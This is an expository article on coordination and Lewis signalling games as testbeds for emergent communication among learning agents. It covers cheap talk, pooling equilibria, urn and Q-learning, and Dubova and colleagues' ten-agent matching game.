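# Coordination games as a testbed for the emergence of communication in learning populations

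## What is a coordination game with a speaker and a listener?

In a coordination game, players do best when their choices fit together, and more than one combination works. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Economists and philosophers have used such games since the 1960s to explain how customs, currencies and the meanings of words can arise without anyone decreeing them. Computer scientists put learning programs that share no language into a small coordination game, let one program send a message to another, and watch whether the messages come to mean anything. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications of this sort and credits a game from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) with shaping the whole field.

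### Two players and no message

Lewis begins with two people who want to meet. Neither cares much where, but each must pick a place without knowing the other's choice. With only two places, A and B, a small table can show every outcome. Each cell lists the players' payoffs, numbers that measure how good the outcome is for each player, with player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
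|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could have done better by changing only their own choice. As Lewis puts it, nobody regrets their choice after learning how the others chose. Both players choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. Both players can also toss a fair coin, which is a worse equilibrium. Each then succeeds half the time whatever they do, so neither gains by changing. This equilibrium is fragile because as soon as one player leans slightly towards A, the other does best by always choosing A. Two players with no experience of each other start roughly at this equilibrium.

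The payoffs give players no reason to choose A over B. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that people often coordinate anyway by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out. For people who had to meet in New York and had not agreed on a place, Grand Central Station was a focal point.

Lewis uses "convention" to mean a group's settled answer to a recurring problem. He counts a regularity in the group's behaviour as a convention when everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and everyone prefers general conformity provided that nearly all the others conform. There must also be an alternative regularity that would have worked if people had conformed to it instead. This last condition makes conventions arbitrary. For example, a country that drives on the right could have driven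 on the left.

The philosopher W. V. Quine had argued that language cannot rest on convention if conventions are agreements, because people would have needed a language to make the first agreement. Lewis answered that a convention needs no agreement, only a recurring coordination problem and players who adjust to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of prisoners of war who came to use cigarettes as money with nobody in charge.

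Lewis's definition requires that all of this be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This condition is hard to apply to learning programs, and later philosophers have criticized it for reasons unrelated to computers. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, because its arbitrariness depends on their situation rather than on what they believe. *Convention for One* (2026) keeps only the core of Lewis's account, that a convention is an arbitrary solution to a coordination problem. Two simple programs can have a convention in that sense, which is all the experiments require.

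### A free message before the choice

Suppose now that one player, the speaker, can send a message to the other, the listener, before the choice. Sending the message does not directly lower the speaker's payoff or commit the speaker to anything, and the listener cannot check whether it is true. Economists call this cheap talk.

A speaker's remark can help two players coordinate on a good outcome. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together in a town with four eateries. Dinner together is worth 3 to each of them at any of three eateries, but only 1 at the fourth, which is at the railway station. Anyone who eats alone gets nothing, or less than nothing at the station. Susan says she is going to Eatery 2. Roberto has good reason to believe her, because she would want him to believe the remark only if it were true, which makes it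 "self-signalling". The remark is also "self-committing", because if she thinks he believes it, going there is her own best choice. They meet there, and each gets 3. If the station had been the town's focal point and they had relied on it without talking, each would have got 1.

Experiments with people support this, at least when only one person can speak. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, reports on a game where two players want to end up together but prefer different venues. Without messages, pairs coordinated 41% of the time. When both players announced their plans at once, coordination rose only to 55% because the announcements often clashed. When only one player could speak, pairs coordinated 95% of the time, nearly always at the speaker's preferred venue.

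Most of the games that follow remove even this mild conflict by giving both players the same payoff, so neither gains by misleading the other. The players still have to understand each other, which Susan and Roberto can do because they both speak English. Without a common language, "Eatery 2" is just a noise, and any other noise would work as well if Roberto interpreted it correctly. (In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a job applicant could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, if the employer understood.) The players lack a shared code, a mapping between messages and actions or between messages and states of the world. The speaker's code determines which message it sends, the listener's code determines what it does in response, and communication works only when the two codes match. An agent that plays both roles may have one code as speaker and a different one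 as listener. It is also always an equilibrium for the speaker to babble and the listener to ignore the messages.

### The Lewis signalling game

The Lewis signalling game is Lewis's model of how a speaker's and a listener's codes come to match. The speaker sees a state of the world that is hidden from the listener, who must choose the act that suits it. In the smallest version, chance picks state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The speaker sees the state and sends message *a* or message *b*. The listener sees only the message and performs act 1 or act 2. Both receive a payoff of 1 if the act fits the state and 0 if it does not.

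| | Listener performs act 1 | Listener performs act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **State 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are the same as in the meeting game, but the row is now chosen at random, and the speaker can only report it.

A signalling system is a pair of codes that lets the listener choose correctly every time. This game has exactly two.

| | Speaker's code | Listener's code |
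|---|---|---|
| **System 1** | state 1 → *a*, state 2 → *b* | *a* → act 1, *b* → act 2 |
| **System 2** | state 1 → *b*, state 2 → *a* | *b* → act 1, *a* → act 2 |

Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, lists every available code. The speaker has the two in the table, plus "always send *a*" and "always send *b*". The listener also has four, making sixteen pairs. Two of these pairs are the signalling systems, which give both players a payoff of 1 in every round. Two more combine the speaker's code from one system with the listener's code from the other, so the listener is wrong every time and both players earn nothing. In the remaining twelve, at least one player always uses the same message or the same act, and the pair succeeds half the time on average, as it would with no messages.

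There is no reason in the game to call state 1 *a* rather than *b*, so the meaning of a message depends entirely on which signalling system the players end up in. Any reshuffling of the messages turns one system into another, so the number of systems grows quickly, from six with three states to twenty-four with four.

People can develop such a system from scratch. Crawford describes experiments in which Andreas Blume and colleagues scrambled the message labels so that subjects could not use a common language. Informative communication usually emerged anyway, though more slowly than when subjects could use one.

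### Messages about the world and messages about oneself

In the Lewis game, the message is about something outside both players, while Susan's remark is about what she is going to do. Farrell and Rabin treat talk about private information and talk about intentions as separate topics, and the experiments with learning agents fall into the same two groups.

The matching game is a coordination game in which both players are rewarded for choosing the same action and nothing about the world is hidden. *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures* (Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone, 2020) uses a version with four actions and four messages. The speaker picks an action and a message, and the listener receives the message before picking an action. Unlike in a Lewis signaling game, there is no state to report, so the message can usefully convey only the speaker's own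 action, like a driver's indicator light.

In the Lewis game, the hidden state changes at random, so a pair that doesn't use messages can succeed only half the time. In the matching game, the speaker chooses its own action, which need not vary. If the speaker chooses A on every round, the listener has nothing to learn from its messages and can collect the full reward by always choosing A too. The speaker's control over its action is the only difference between the games, since if a coin chose the action instead, the matching game would be a Lewis game with that action as the hidden state.

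### Players that learn

In Lewis's model, players reach a convention by reasoning. According to *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Brian Skyrms recast the model in evolutionary terms, replacing rational choice with natural selection or, sometimes, simple forms of learning. The agents in the experiments are learners of this sort.

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error. On each trial it makes a choice, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned high rewards. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, explains the simplest version with urns. The speaker has an urn of message balls for each state, and the listener has an urn of act balls for each message. Each player chooses by drawing a ball at random from the relevant urn. If the state is 1, the speaker draws *a*, and the listener draws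 act 1, both earn a reward of 1. The speaker then adds another *a* ball to its state-1 urn, and the listener adds another act-1 ball to its *a* urn. If each urn began with one ball of each kind, the chance of success in state 1 has now risen from 1/2 to 11/18, or about 61%. In state 2 it has fallen to 5/12, or about 42%, because the speaker still sends *a* half the time and the listener is now more likely to choose act 1 when it receives *a*. The average across the two states has risen from 50% to a little over 51%. The code forms through many such small steps, and chance in the early ones can influence which signalling system the pair develops.

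Many learners keep estimates instead of balls. For each action it could take, the agent stores a guess at the reward, and after each trial it moves that guess part of the way towards the reward it actually received:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

Here α, the learning rate, is a small fraction. With α at 0.1, an estimate of 0.5 becomes 0.55 after a reward of 1 and 0.45 after a reward of 0. Q-learning, which Dubova and colleagues use, adds a term to this rule for the rewards that may follow later. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate could get stuck on the first one that worked, so it also has to explore. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a common way to do this, in which the agent chooses at random with some small probability and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. When a speaker in a communication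 game acts at random, its message may no longer match its action, and the listener then learns from a misleading example.

A neural network replaces the urns or the table of estimates with a long formula that has many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a description of the situation, including any message received, and its output is an estimate of the reward for each action. After a trial, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have brought the estimate closer to the actual reward. The agent can respond to situations it has never met based on their similarity to ones it has, where a table would have only a blank entry. But because all situations share the same weights, an adjustment meant for one message can disturb the response to another. Dubova and colleagues' agents are small, simple networks in which numbers pass in one direction,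 from input to output.

A population is a group of such learners that meet in pairs for successive games. Without a central controller, each member adjusts only itself, using what it observes and the rewards it receives, and nobody tells it what the signals mean. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. That environment keeps changing as the others learn. For example, a listener may have just learned that *a* goes with action 1 when the speaker, still adjusting to earlier failures, starts using *b* for it. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025) points out that the mathematical guarantees that a lone learner will settle on good behaviour therefore no longer hold. A popular remedy is to let the agents share information only during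 training, for instance through a common evaluator that sees everyone's actions. Dubova and colleagues tried to avoid such central optimisation, arguing that it makes simulations more brittle and less adaptable, and that groups of people settle on new conventions quickly without it.

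## Why study communication in so small a game, and how is it set up?

### From Lewis's model to deep learning

Small games came first in this field, and larger ones followed as learning programs improved. The early work runs from Lewis and Skyrms to the computer scientist Luc Steels, who in the 1990s began building populations of agents, some of them robots, that played what he called language games. In a typical game, two agents look at the same few objects. The speaker chooses an object and says a word for it, inventing one if it has none. The listener guesses which object the speaker meant, and after a wrong guess the speaker points to the right one. Over thousands of rounds, a population can settle on a common vocabulary.

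Other researchers asked how a code changes as it passes from one generation to the next. *The rise and evolution of a referential code* (Chrupała, 2026) covers this work alongside the signalling games. In iterated learning, for example, each generation learns the code from the previous generation's use of it, and the code gains structure that no one built in.

Neural networks became common in this research between 2016 and 2018, according to Peters and colleagues. Most of the new experiments used a referential game, a relative of Lewis's game in which the speaker sees a target, such as a picture, and the listener must pick it out from several candidates. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), the two agents shared no weights, and their only feedback was whether the listener had picked the right candidate. Agents limited to two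 symbols per message used 31 different messages and succeeded 92% of the time, while agents allowed ten symbols used 355 and succeeded 98.5% of the time. The review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) credits deep networks with making it possible to study realistic images, complex tasks and conversations of several turns.

Few researchers now study matrix games, in which a table like those in the previous section sets the payoffs. Peters and colleagues list more than 80 publications that use referential games and only 17 under "other", a mixed group that includes matrix games with messages. They place Dubova and colleagues' paper among the referential games, though its speaker has no target to describe. The whole field has also shrunk, from a peak of 41 publications in 2020 to 16 in 2023. Peters and colleagues suggest that this happened because workshops on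 the topic stopped and researchers moved to language models.

### The case for a minimal game

In a referential game, agents only send and interpret messages, so a rising score almost certainly means that they communicate better. In a matrix game with a message channel, agents also act, so they can raise their score by acting better while ignoring the messages. A researcher who wants to know whether messages make any difference therefore needs a game in which agents both talk and act. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, recommend matrix games with a message channel because they are the simplest games of this kind. They add that these games are quick to learn, easy to adapt to different degrees of common interest, and usually produce behaviour that a person can interpret.

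Small games also have a known best score. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, puts the value of communication in the two-state Lewis game at exactly 0.5 per round, the gap between guessing and a signalling system. In a matching game with four actions, two players who choose at random and ignore the messages match a quarter of the time, while a perfect code lets them match every time. A score of 60% is therefore well above chance but short of the best possible. In a simulated landscape where agents hunt for food, the best possible score may be unknown, so a researcher cannot easily tell whether a low score comes from a poor code or a hard task.

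The equilibria are also known in advance, including the 24 equally good codes for four messages and four actions. Garrido-Merchán concludes that two separate training runs will generally produce incompatible codes. This isn't a sign of an error, because the game gives agents no reason to prefer one pairing of messages and actions over another.

Luck in the early rounds influences the result, so a single run is weak evidence about a learning method. Small games take little compute, which makes many runs practical. Dubova and colleagues ran 120,000 rounds per simulation and repeated every condition five or ten times. Their three experiments total 1,300 simulations, or 156 million rounds.

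A researcher can also change one thing and leave the rest alone. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) keeps the Lewis game and the random pairing of agents from a population, but places the speaker and listener in separate environments with very few observations in common. Any difference from the usual result then clearly comes from that change. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) uses a referential game with simple networks and gives another reason to start with a plain game. The best result such a system can reach is a baseline that a more elaborate system has to beat to justify its complexity.

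Dubova and colleagues chose a simple game and a standard learning method to make as few assumptions as possible, so that their results would apply widely. This is a reasonable hope, but results from a small game can still depend heavily on the few assumptions it makes. Theirs makes several that Lewis's model does not need, such as a penalty and a form of correction after failure.

### The rules of the 2020 game

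Each simulation has ten agents. In every round, the program picks one agent at random, then picks a partner from those the interaction network allows it to meet. It randomly assigns one to be the speaker and the other the listener.

The two then play the matching game with its four actions and four messages. If their actions match, both agents receive a fixed reward, R. (The main text of the paper has both agents act after the message, while its appendix has the speaker choose its action and message together. The two versions are equivalent, because the speaker learns nothing new in between.)

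Each agent also pays an action penalty when it overuses an action. If an agent chooses action A, the program adds this amount to its reward:

min(0, 1/4 − p)

Here p is the share of the agent's last 100 choices that were A. The penalty is zero if the agent chose A 25 times or fewer, 0.15 if it chose A 40 times, and 0.75 if it chose A all 100 times. The penalty discourages agents from all settling on a single action, which would let them match without messages.

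An agent has the same network in both roles, but the inputs and outputs differ slightly.

| | As speaker | As listener |
|---|---|---|
| **Role** | a marker for "speaker" | a marker for "listener" |
| **Second input** | a random input | the speaker's message |
| **History** | the share of each action in its own recent choices | the same |
| **Outputs used** | an action and a message | an action |

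The network always takes the option with the highest estimate, so identical inputs would always lead to the same choice. The random input lets the speaker vary its action from round to round. The network also receives the history because the penalty depends on it. Without the history, the agent could not detect why the same action earned more on some occasions than on others.

An agent receives no input that identifies its partner, so it cannot adapt its code to individual neighbours, even if their codes differ. It has to find one way of speaking and one way of listening that work tolerably well with all its neighbours.

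The network's inputs feed a hidden layer of 25 intermediate results, which feeds a second hidden layer of 15. The network computes each result as a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before and replaces negative sums with zero. It uses the second hidden layer to compute four estimates for the actions and four for the messages, and it ignores the message estimates when the agent is listening. The network has fewer than a thousand weights.

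The agents learn by deep Q-learning, the neural-network version of the estimate-updating rule described in the previous section. Each agent stores the rounds it plays in a memory and trains on samples of them, which moves its estimate for each sampled action towards the reward that followed. In 120,000 rounds, an agent plays about 24,000 times, roughly half of them as speaker.

### Correction after a failure

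Agents learn slowly from reward alone. At the start about three rounds in four fail, and a listener learns from a failure only that its choice was wrong, not which of the other three actions was right. Dubova and colleagues therefore add a second way to learn from failures, which they call supervised feedback. For a share of an agent's failed rounds, the program stores the partner's action in the agent's memory as the correct response to that message. They vary this share from 0 to 90% across experiments.

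The game has no right answer for a teacher to know, so the supervised correction uses only what the partner did and does not impose any particular code. It resembles the pointing in Steels's language games. Dubova and colleagues justify it by arguing that people learning a language often get similar partial feedback. The correction does give the agent information that reward alone would not, so the simulations with a supervised share of zero are the cleanest test of whether reward alone can produce a code.

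### One round, step by step

Suppose the program draws agent 3 as speaker and agent 7 as listener. The actions are A, B, C and D, and the messages are *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, so that the labels don't suggest a link between messages and actions.

1. Agent 3 receives the speaker marker, a random input and its history. Its highest action estimate is for B and its highest message estimate is for *y*, so it chooses B and sends *y*.
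2. Agent 7 receives the listener marker, the message *y* and its own history. Its highest estimate is for B, so it chooses B.
3. The actions match, and both agents earn R.
4. Agent 3 has chosen B in 24 of its last 100 rounds and pays no penalty. Agent 7 has chosen it in 31 and pays 0.06, which leaves it with R − 0.06.
5. Both store the round. Later training raises or lowers agent 3's estimates for B and *y*, and agent 7's estimate for B after *y*, depending on whether they were below or above what the agent earned.

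If agent 7 had chosen D, neither agent would have earned R. Agent 7 might then have stored the failure unchanged, which would lower its estimate for D after *y*. Or the program might have rewritten the round in agent 7's memory so that B became the correct response to *y*, which would teach agent 7 directly how agent 3 used the message.

### Why the roles change

In many experiments one agent always speaks and the other always listens. Peters and colleagues object that the messages then tend to become commands for the listener to obey, and they recommend symmetric settings, such as those that assign roles at random. In the matching game a message still works rather like a command within a round, since the listener's best response is to do what the speaker is doing. But the speaker will be a listener a few rounds later.

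The more important benefit is that an agent in both roles has two codes, one for sending and one for responding, which a researcher can compare. The rules don't require the two to agree. An agent could send *y* when it does B and respond to *y* with D, and still match every time if its partners had adapted to both habits. A person who used a word in one sense and understood it in another would be very odd, so whether agents end up with one code or two bears on how language-like their behaviour is.

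The same split appears in Chrupała's simulation of honeybees, which dance to tell nestmates where food is. Each colony has one inherited trait for how its bees dance and another for how they interpret a dance. If the way they dance changes but their interpretation doesn't, communication suffers.

### Why the reward is shared

Shared reward removes any motive to mislead, and a 1982 theorem by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel shows how much difference this makes. In their model, the speaker sees a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and sends a message to the listener, who then picks a number. The listener wants to match the speaker's number, but the speaker wants the listener's pick to be higher by a small amount *b*. If the listener believed exact reports, the speaker would exaggerate, so exact reports cannot last.

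Coarse messages can be honest even when the speaker wants the listener to choose a number slightly above the true one. Suppose this bias, *b*, is 0.1, and the speaker says only "low" for numbers below 0.3 and "high" for numbers above it. The listener responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker who sees exactly 0.3 wants the listener to choose 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so either message suits that speaker equally well. Speakers with smaller numbers prefer "low" and speakers with larger numbers prefer "high", so no one gains by lying and the code is stable.

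Crawford and Sobel showed that there can be at most N such ranges, where N is the largest whole number for which 2*b*N(N − 1) is less than 1. Garrido-Merchán calculates that there can be up to three ranges with *b* = 0.05, two with *b* = 0.1, and only one with *b* = 0.25, in which case the messages carry no information. Adding more symbols to the channel does not change these limits.

If agents with partly opposed interests do not communicate, a researcher has to ask whether communicating would have benefited them. Lowe and colleagues' experiments use two agents whose interests are partly opposed, because each has its own payoff table. Peters and colleagues found that most studies avoid the problem by making the agents fully cooperative.

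Dubova and colleagues' game is almost fully cooperative, since the players share the reward for matching but each receives its own penalty. The speaker has no reason to mislead, because its penalty depends only on its own action, and once it has chosen that action it can only gain from being matched. A listener that has overused B, however, might do better to miss a match on B if the penalty for using it again were larger than the reward, R. Dubova and colleagues do not give the value of R, so it is unclear whether this could happen.

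### Why there are four actions and no central trainer

With four messages and four actions, a researcher can write down everything an agent does with messages. A code is a four-by-four table in which each cell holds the probability of an action given a message. Each of the ten agents has two codes, which makes twenty tables, or 320 numbers, so a researcher can compare every pair of agents directly. This comparison would be much harder with the 355 messages of the 2018 experiment, where two agents might agree on common messages and differ on rare ones.

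It matters that the agents learn separately, because a central trainer could remove the problem the game is about. Garrido-Merchán points out that a game with a common payoff is easy for a single planner who chooses everyone's actions, since the planner can pick any one of the best combinations. Agents who choose separately must also settle on the same one. With 24 equally good codes available, agreeing on one is most of the difficulty. Dubova and colleagues' agents have to do this through their own encounters, as Steels's did.

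### What the game leaves out

The agents perceive nothing and choose among four unlabelled actions, so no picture or sound makes B more like C than like D. Dubova and colleagues call the game "amodal" for this reason and suggest repeating their tests in games with realistic perception.

The game also has no world for the agents to talk about, so they have no occasion to describe an object, report an earlier event or mention anything out of sight. *From Grunts to Grammar* (2025) uses a richer setting, in which agents move around a shared grid, each with partial knowledge of the grid and of the other agents, and cooperate on tasks such as collecting valuable targets or performing actions in a set order. They learn both to act and to communicate from scratch, and some of their messages refer to things that are not present.

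Each message in the matching game is a single symbol, so nothing like word order or grammar can develop. The agents don't need it, since they have four symbols for four actions. The listener cannot reply or ask what a message meant. The same ten agents play throughout a simulation, so no newcomer has to learn the code from those who already use it.

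## Why do learners often ignore the messages?

In the matching game, learners that settle into always choosing the same action have nothing to gain from a code. In the Lewis game, where the state is hidden, ignoring the messages lowers their payoff, but learners sometimes end up with a poor code anyway.

### Pooling in the two games

Pooling is behaviour in which an agent sends the same message or takes the same action whatever the circumstances, so that messages carry no information. The name comes from the Lewis game, where a speaker that sends the same message in every state pools the states together. Suppose there are four equally likely states and the speaker always sends *w*. The listener can then do no better than always choose the same act, which is right in one state out of four. The pair would earn the full reward with a signalling system, but earns only 1/4 of it on average by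 pooling.

In the matching game, the speaker's own action takes the place of the hidden state, and the speaker can keep it fixed.

| Behaviour | Lewis game, four states | Matching game, four actions |
|---|---|---|
| Listener always does the same thing, state or speaker's action varies at random | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Both players always choose A | impossible, since chance picks the state | 1 |
| Perfect code | 1 | 1 |

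Suppose the speaker chooses A, its favourite action, with probability *q*, and the listener ignores the messages and always chooses A. They then match with probability *q*. A perfect code would let them match every time, so it would raise the match rate by 1 − *q*. That gain is 0.75 when the speaker chooses at random (*q* = 1/4), 0.3 when it chooses A 70% of the time, and zero when it always chooses A. The same calculation applies to a Lewis game in which the most common state has probability *q*, but there *q* is fixed because the speaker does not choose the state, whereas in the matching game *q* can rise as the speaker learns.

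Garrido-Merchán points out that ignoring the messages is always an equilibrium, so a training run that ends with an unused channel may have converged correctly to one of the game's equilibria. In that case, the remedy is to steer the agents towards a different equilibrium, and a larger channel will not help.

### What learners do when the state is hidden

Pooling lowers payoffs in Lewis games, and simple learners can avoid it in at least some of them. Argiento and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, proved that two urn learners approach perfect coordination when there are two equally likely states, even though the game has other equilibria.

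Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, explain why pooling cannot last when there are two equally likely states. They imagine a large population of speakers and another of listeners, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. If everyone pools, everyone earns 1/2. A few speakers and listeners who use the same signalling system also earn 1/2 against the majority, but they earn 1 when they meet each other. Their numbers therefore grow until the signalling system takes over.

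With three or more states, a population or a pair of learners can get stuck in a partial pooling equilibrium, where the messages carry some but not all of the information about the state. Huttegger and colleagues give an example with three equally likely states, three messages and three acts.

| State | Speaker sends | Listener does | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | act 1 or act 2, half the time each | 1/2 |
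| 2 | *a* | act 1 or act 2, half the time each | 1/2 |
| 3 | *b* or *c*, half the time each | act 3 | 1 |

The average payoff is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1)/3, or 2/3. The pair wastes a message, because *b* and *c* both stand for state 3 while *a* has to cover states 1 and 2. The pair could do better by keeping *c* for state 3 and using *b* for state 2. But if only the speaker makes this change, the listener still responds to *b* with act 3, so the pair always fails in state 2 and the average falls to 1/2. If only the listener changes and responds to *b* with act 2, the pair fails whenever the speaker uses *b* for state 3, and the average also falls to 1/2. Both have to change together, and learners who each adjust to the other cannot arrange that.

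The pair can escape if one of the synonyms falls out of use. If the speaker comes to send only *c* in state 3, the listener's response to *b* no longer affects payoffs, so the listener could switch to act 2 without loss. The speaker could then do better by sending *b* in state 2. As long as the speaker uses both synonyms, though, selection pulls the population back. In Huttegger and colleagues' simulations, about 4.7% of random starting points led to partial pooling.

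Individual learners get stuck more often. Barrett simulated urn learners and counted the runs that failed to reach a signalling system.

| Number of states and messages | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 21.9% |
| 8 | 59.4% |

The four-state game has as many messages as Dubova and colleagues' matching game, so even with a hidden state, more than a fifth of runs ended with an imperfect code.

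In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018) proved which codes urn learners can end with. The pair's expected payoff rises on average and settles at some value. In the final code, a message may stand for several states, or a state may have several messages, but a message that stands for several states never has synonyms. Learners have a positive probability of ending with any code of this form, including the three-state example above. The success rate of such a code is therefore the number of separate groups of linked states and messages divided by the number of states. The example has two groups, one around *a* and one around state 3, so it succeeds 2/3 of the time. With four states and four messages, the possible success rates are 1/2, 3/4 and 1. All are higher than the 1/4 expected from guessing, so urn learners always end up with messages that carry some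 information.

This result assumes that all states are equally likely. Skyrms's *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* shows that total pooling can also evolve when they are not, even in the two-state game. If state 1 occurs 90% of the time, a listener who always performs act 1 succeeds 90% of the time, while a listener who responds to messages that are still random succeeds only half the time. The few listeners who respond to messages do so much worse than the rest that they decline before speakers start sending informative ones. Pooling becomes more likely as the gap between the probabilities grows, but it also does less harm, since a listener who ignores the messages is wrong only when the rare state occurs.

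In the matching game, a speaker that always chooses A has in effect made one state certain.

### Better learners can cure pooling in the Lewis game

Several changes to the learning rule reduce partial pooling. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) found that learners pool less often, and in some cases never, if they also become less likely to repeat choices that failed or if their habits mutate in certain ways. Huttegger and colleagues found that in the two-state game, a mutation rate of 1% reduces the many pooling equilibria to a single unstable point at which all strategies are equally common. The signalling systems survive almost intact, with nearly 99% of each population using the matching strategy.

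Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, found a simple rule that always works. Usually the speaker has one urn for each state, filled with balls that stand for messages. Filling the urn for state 1 with balls for message *a* has no effect on the urn for state 2, so both can fill up with *a* balls. Shearer instead gives the speaker one urn for each message, filled with balls that stand for states. The speaker goes through the messages in a fixed order, drawing a ball from each urn until one matches the state it has seen, and then sends that urn's message. Once nearly all the balls in the urn for *a* stand for state 1, the speaker will rarely send *a* in any other state, so it has to use other messages for those states. The listener chooses its act in the same way.

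Shearer proved that these learners reach a signalling system with probability 1, for any number of states and any state probabilities. But the rule is slow. In one set of simulations with five states of very unequal probability, it took 10 million rounds for 99.1% of 10,000 runs to reach a better than 99.9% chance of success per round. Dubova and colleagues' simulations ran for 120,000 rounds.

None of this helps in the matching game. Partial pooling in a Lewis game earns less than the maximum reward, so a learner that searches better or forgets bad habits can improve. Two agents that always choose A in the matching game already earn the maximum, so even a perfect learner would have no reason to do anything else.

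### Messages before a coordination game

In the 1990s, economists studied the closely related question of whether evolution eliminates the equilibria in which nobody listens when players can talk before a coordination game. They were mostly interested in games where some ways of coordinating are better than others. Kim and Sobel (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication*, use a game with two actions, GOOD and BAD. Players earn 2 each if both choose GOOD, 1 each if both choose BAD, and nothing if they fail to match. Without messages, a population in which everyone plays BAD is stuck, because a player who switches to GOOD alone earns nothing.

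With messages, the population can escape in a few steps.

1. Everyone sends the usual message and plays BAD whatever they hear.
2. Nobody sends the other message, so the way players would respond to it has no effect on their payoffs. Players who change their strategies now and then can drift, one by one, towards responding to the unused message with GOOD.
3. Once enough of them would respond that way, a player who sends the unused message and plays GOOD earns 2 instead of 1.
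4. Others adopt the same strategy, until everyone plays GOOD.

Kim and Sobel proved that this leads to the best payoff in every game where one pair of payoffs is better for both players than all the others. Their proof assumes that players change strategies one at a time and never stop changing, and that a player may adopt any strategy that does at least as well as its current one but never a worse one. They cannot say how long the process takes but suspect it could be slow.

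*Neutrally Stable Outcomes in Cheap-Talk Coordination Games* (Banerjee and Weibull, 2000) shows how the bad equilibrium can persist if players punish anyone who sends an unfamiliar message. In the GOOD and BAD game, if they respond to the message by playing GOOD a third of the time and BAD otherwise, the sender earns only 2/3 on average whichever action it plays, less than the 1 it would have earned by conforming. The threat doesn't lower the players' own payoffs as long as nobody sends the message.

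Banerjee and Weibull also found stable equilibria between the two extremes, in which players choose at random among a group of *n* messages, play GOOD when their messages differ, and play BAD when they match. Messages match with probability 1/*n*, so the average payoff is 2 − 1/*n*, which is 1.5 with two messages and 1.75 with four. The messages have no meaning of the usual kind, since players only check whether the two messages differ.

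Players gain nothing from punishing a message that nobody sends, so the habit of punishing it can slowly disappear, and the message can then come into use. Banerjee and Weibull accept this but consider it unlikely except in the very long run, which is their main disagreement with Kim and Sobel.

Random messages can also keep a population from escaping a poor outcome. If players "speak randomly and refuse to listen", as Hurkens and Schlag (1999) put it in *Communication, Coordination, and Efficiency in Evolutionary One-Population Models*, every message is in use and there is no spare one to exploit. When players have separate roles, a population can still drift until some message falls out of use. Hurkens and Schlag show that this may not happen when all players come from one population and have no separate roles. In their example, players choose among all the messages with equal probability,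 play the worst action if the two messages are the same, and play the second-worst otherwise. A player who favoured one message would match its partner's message more often and earn less, so the population does not drift. With ten messages and three actions worth 10, 2 and 1, the population earns 1.9 on average when it could earn 10. However, a group of newcomers making up less than 2% of the population could overturn this outcome.

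Hurkens and Schlag found that only the best outcome is stable if a player can publicly commit to an action. The same is true if a player can publicly make itself unable to hear messages, because the other players can come to expect the best action from that player and respond by playing it too.

All these results concern whether a population reaches the best payoff, which it can do while ignoring messages. Kim and Sobel's stable set contains every pattern of play that earns the best payoff. In one such pattern, which they use in their proof, everyone sends the same message and plays GOOD regardless of what they hear. Messages help the population reach the best payoff, and then players can ignore them. In the matching game, every match earns the same reward, so a population in which everyone always chooses A already has the best payoff, and this kind of evolution puts no pressure on it to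 change.

### Neural networks in a game with fixed payoffs

Lowe and colleagues found much the same behaviour in neural networks. They trained pairs of agents on games with two, four or eight actions per player and four, six or ten messages, always with more messages than actions. In each round, a randomly chosen agent sent a message, the other saw it and could reply, and then both acted at the same time. Both agents could see the payoff table, which stayed the same from round to round.

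The agents learned by REINFORCE, which makes a choice more likely when the reward is higher than the agent predicted and less likely when it is lower. Lowe and colleagues also gave each agent a small bonus for varying its choices, a standard way to encourage exploration, and tuned the size of the bonus.

The agents did not learn to communicate under any payoff table that Lowe and colleagues tried. When the two agents' interests partly agreed, each settled on a single action despite the bonus. When their interests were completely opposed, they cycled between actions. Lowe and colleagues' explanation is that messages are useful here mainly because they reduce an agent's uncertainty about what the other will do. When the payoffs never change, each agent can more easily adapt to the other's actions directly.

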